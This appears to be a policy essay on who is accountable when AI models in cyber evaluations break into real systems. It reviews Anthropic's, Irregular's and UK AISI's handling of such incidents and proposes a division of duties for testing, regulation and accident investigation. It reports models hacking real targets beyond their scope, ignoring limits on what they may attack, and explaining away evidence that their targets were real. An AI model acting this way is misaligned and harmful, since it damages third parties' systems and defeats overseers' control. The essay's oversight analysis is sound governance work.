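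Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Occasional checks of the records are therefore a poor substitute for testing the network beforehand and monitoring each run.

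Anthropic told Irregular and the three affected organizations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, though it could not reach one of the organizations at first. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July. OpenAI and Irregular both say the affected parties have been informed, but neither makes clear who told them or when. A company whose systems an AI agent has entered should not have to wait while a developer and its contractor work out who will notify it.

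Irregular, the contractor, also explained less to the public than UK AISI did. It waited to publish its account until its customers had commented, and the account omitted the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that the account also lacked dates and named owners for the promised fixes, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. Neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had notified any regulator.

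Anthropic was more generous, writing that it would handle the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." This is a sensible way to get repairs done, and Irregular could do the same. But a victim still wouldn't know who will pay, nor would a regulator know who failed to check the network.

Anthropic's first account also needed correcting. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its makers intended. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, and concluded that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts and employees.

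| | UK AISI's July test | Tests involving Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Who configured the test? | UK AISI | Irregular built the environment; Anthropic wrote the instructions for its models |
| Who supplied the models involved? | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta |
| Who could stop it? | UK AISI, which was not watching live | Irregular and the developers, once they knew |
| Who had to tell the victims? | The report cites no prior assignment; UK AISI did it | The reports cite no prior assignment; Anthropic told those its models had affected |
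| Who answered afterwards? | UK AISI, with a METR review planned | Each developer for its own models, and Irregular in less detail; METR is to investigate Anthropic's incidents |

METR appears in both columns and also investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Its expertise earned it this role, but it needs an invitation each time. OpenAI set the terms of the Hugging Face investigation and limited it to one week of a two-month episode, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

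### One adverse finding before release

Suppose a public institute tests a model that its developer plans to release in six weeks. In 6 of 100 runs, the model ignores an explicit limit on what it may attack. Assume the law lets a regulator order a delay and a separate board investigates accidents. The duties could be divided as follows, with deadlines counted from the day the institute confirms the finding.

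| Duty | Holder | Deadline | Conflict to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the finding | The institute's head of testing, to the developer and regulator together | Day 1 | A developer that controlled the report could delay or soften it |
| Reply with a repair, a plan or a rebuttal | The developer's named safety executive | Day 11 | An institute that designed the repair would later be testing its own work |
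| Decide whether to release | The developer's chief executive | After the reply | A head of product with a sales target would have a reason to dismiss the finding |
| Decide whether to order a delay | The head of the regulator, with written reasons | Day 21 | An institute that also made this decision might shade its results to justify it; an office that promotes AI might avoid it |
| Publish a summary | The institute's director | Day 30, or on release if sooner | A developer or regulator could hide its own mistake |
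| Investigate any later accident | The accident board | Opens when someone reports serious harm or a near miss | A regulator or institute would be judging its own work |

The chief executive and the regulator would make separate decisions. If the regulator didn't order a delay, the developer could release the model but couldn't claim that the regulator had approved it. The same would apply if the regulator missed its deadline, and its head would have to explain the lapse to the legislature. The regulator would still need an emergency power to stop a model that turned out to be dangerous.

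The developer might reasonably reply that the institute's test contained an error, as some of UK AISI's tasks did, or that the model ignored the limit because it recognized a simulation. The safety executive should be able to examine the logs and ask the institute to repeat the test, and the institute should publish the developer's reply beside the finding. A decision on day 21 would give the developer three weeks to repair and retest the model before its planned release date.

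Publication is likely to cause the most friction. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed publication of another assessment but removed nothing. A public institute should not depend on a developer's restraint. The developer could request redactions, a reviewer outside both organizations could rule on them within days, and the institute could say what kind of evidence it had left out.

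If the model later caused serious harm, whoever was running it would have to stop it and tell the victims, ideally within 24 hours of discovering the harm. The accident board would then choose the scope of its investigation. METR has called for investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A board with a legal right to access them could do both without negotiating. As in aviation, courts could use the logs and other facts but not the board's conclusions, and the regulator would have 90 days to respond to the board's recommendations.

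If the institute's own test caused the harm, the institute would be the operator, so it would have to stop the test, tell the victims and explain itself to the board. It could not also lead the investigation, even if it had been open about its mistakes.

Six duty-holders may be too many for a small country. Such a country could let one body test models and publish the results, since those duties support each other, and it could borrow accident investigators from a neighbor. It should be much more reluctant to let its regulator investigate accidents, because the regulator would have to decide whether its own failure to order a delay had contributed to the harm.
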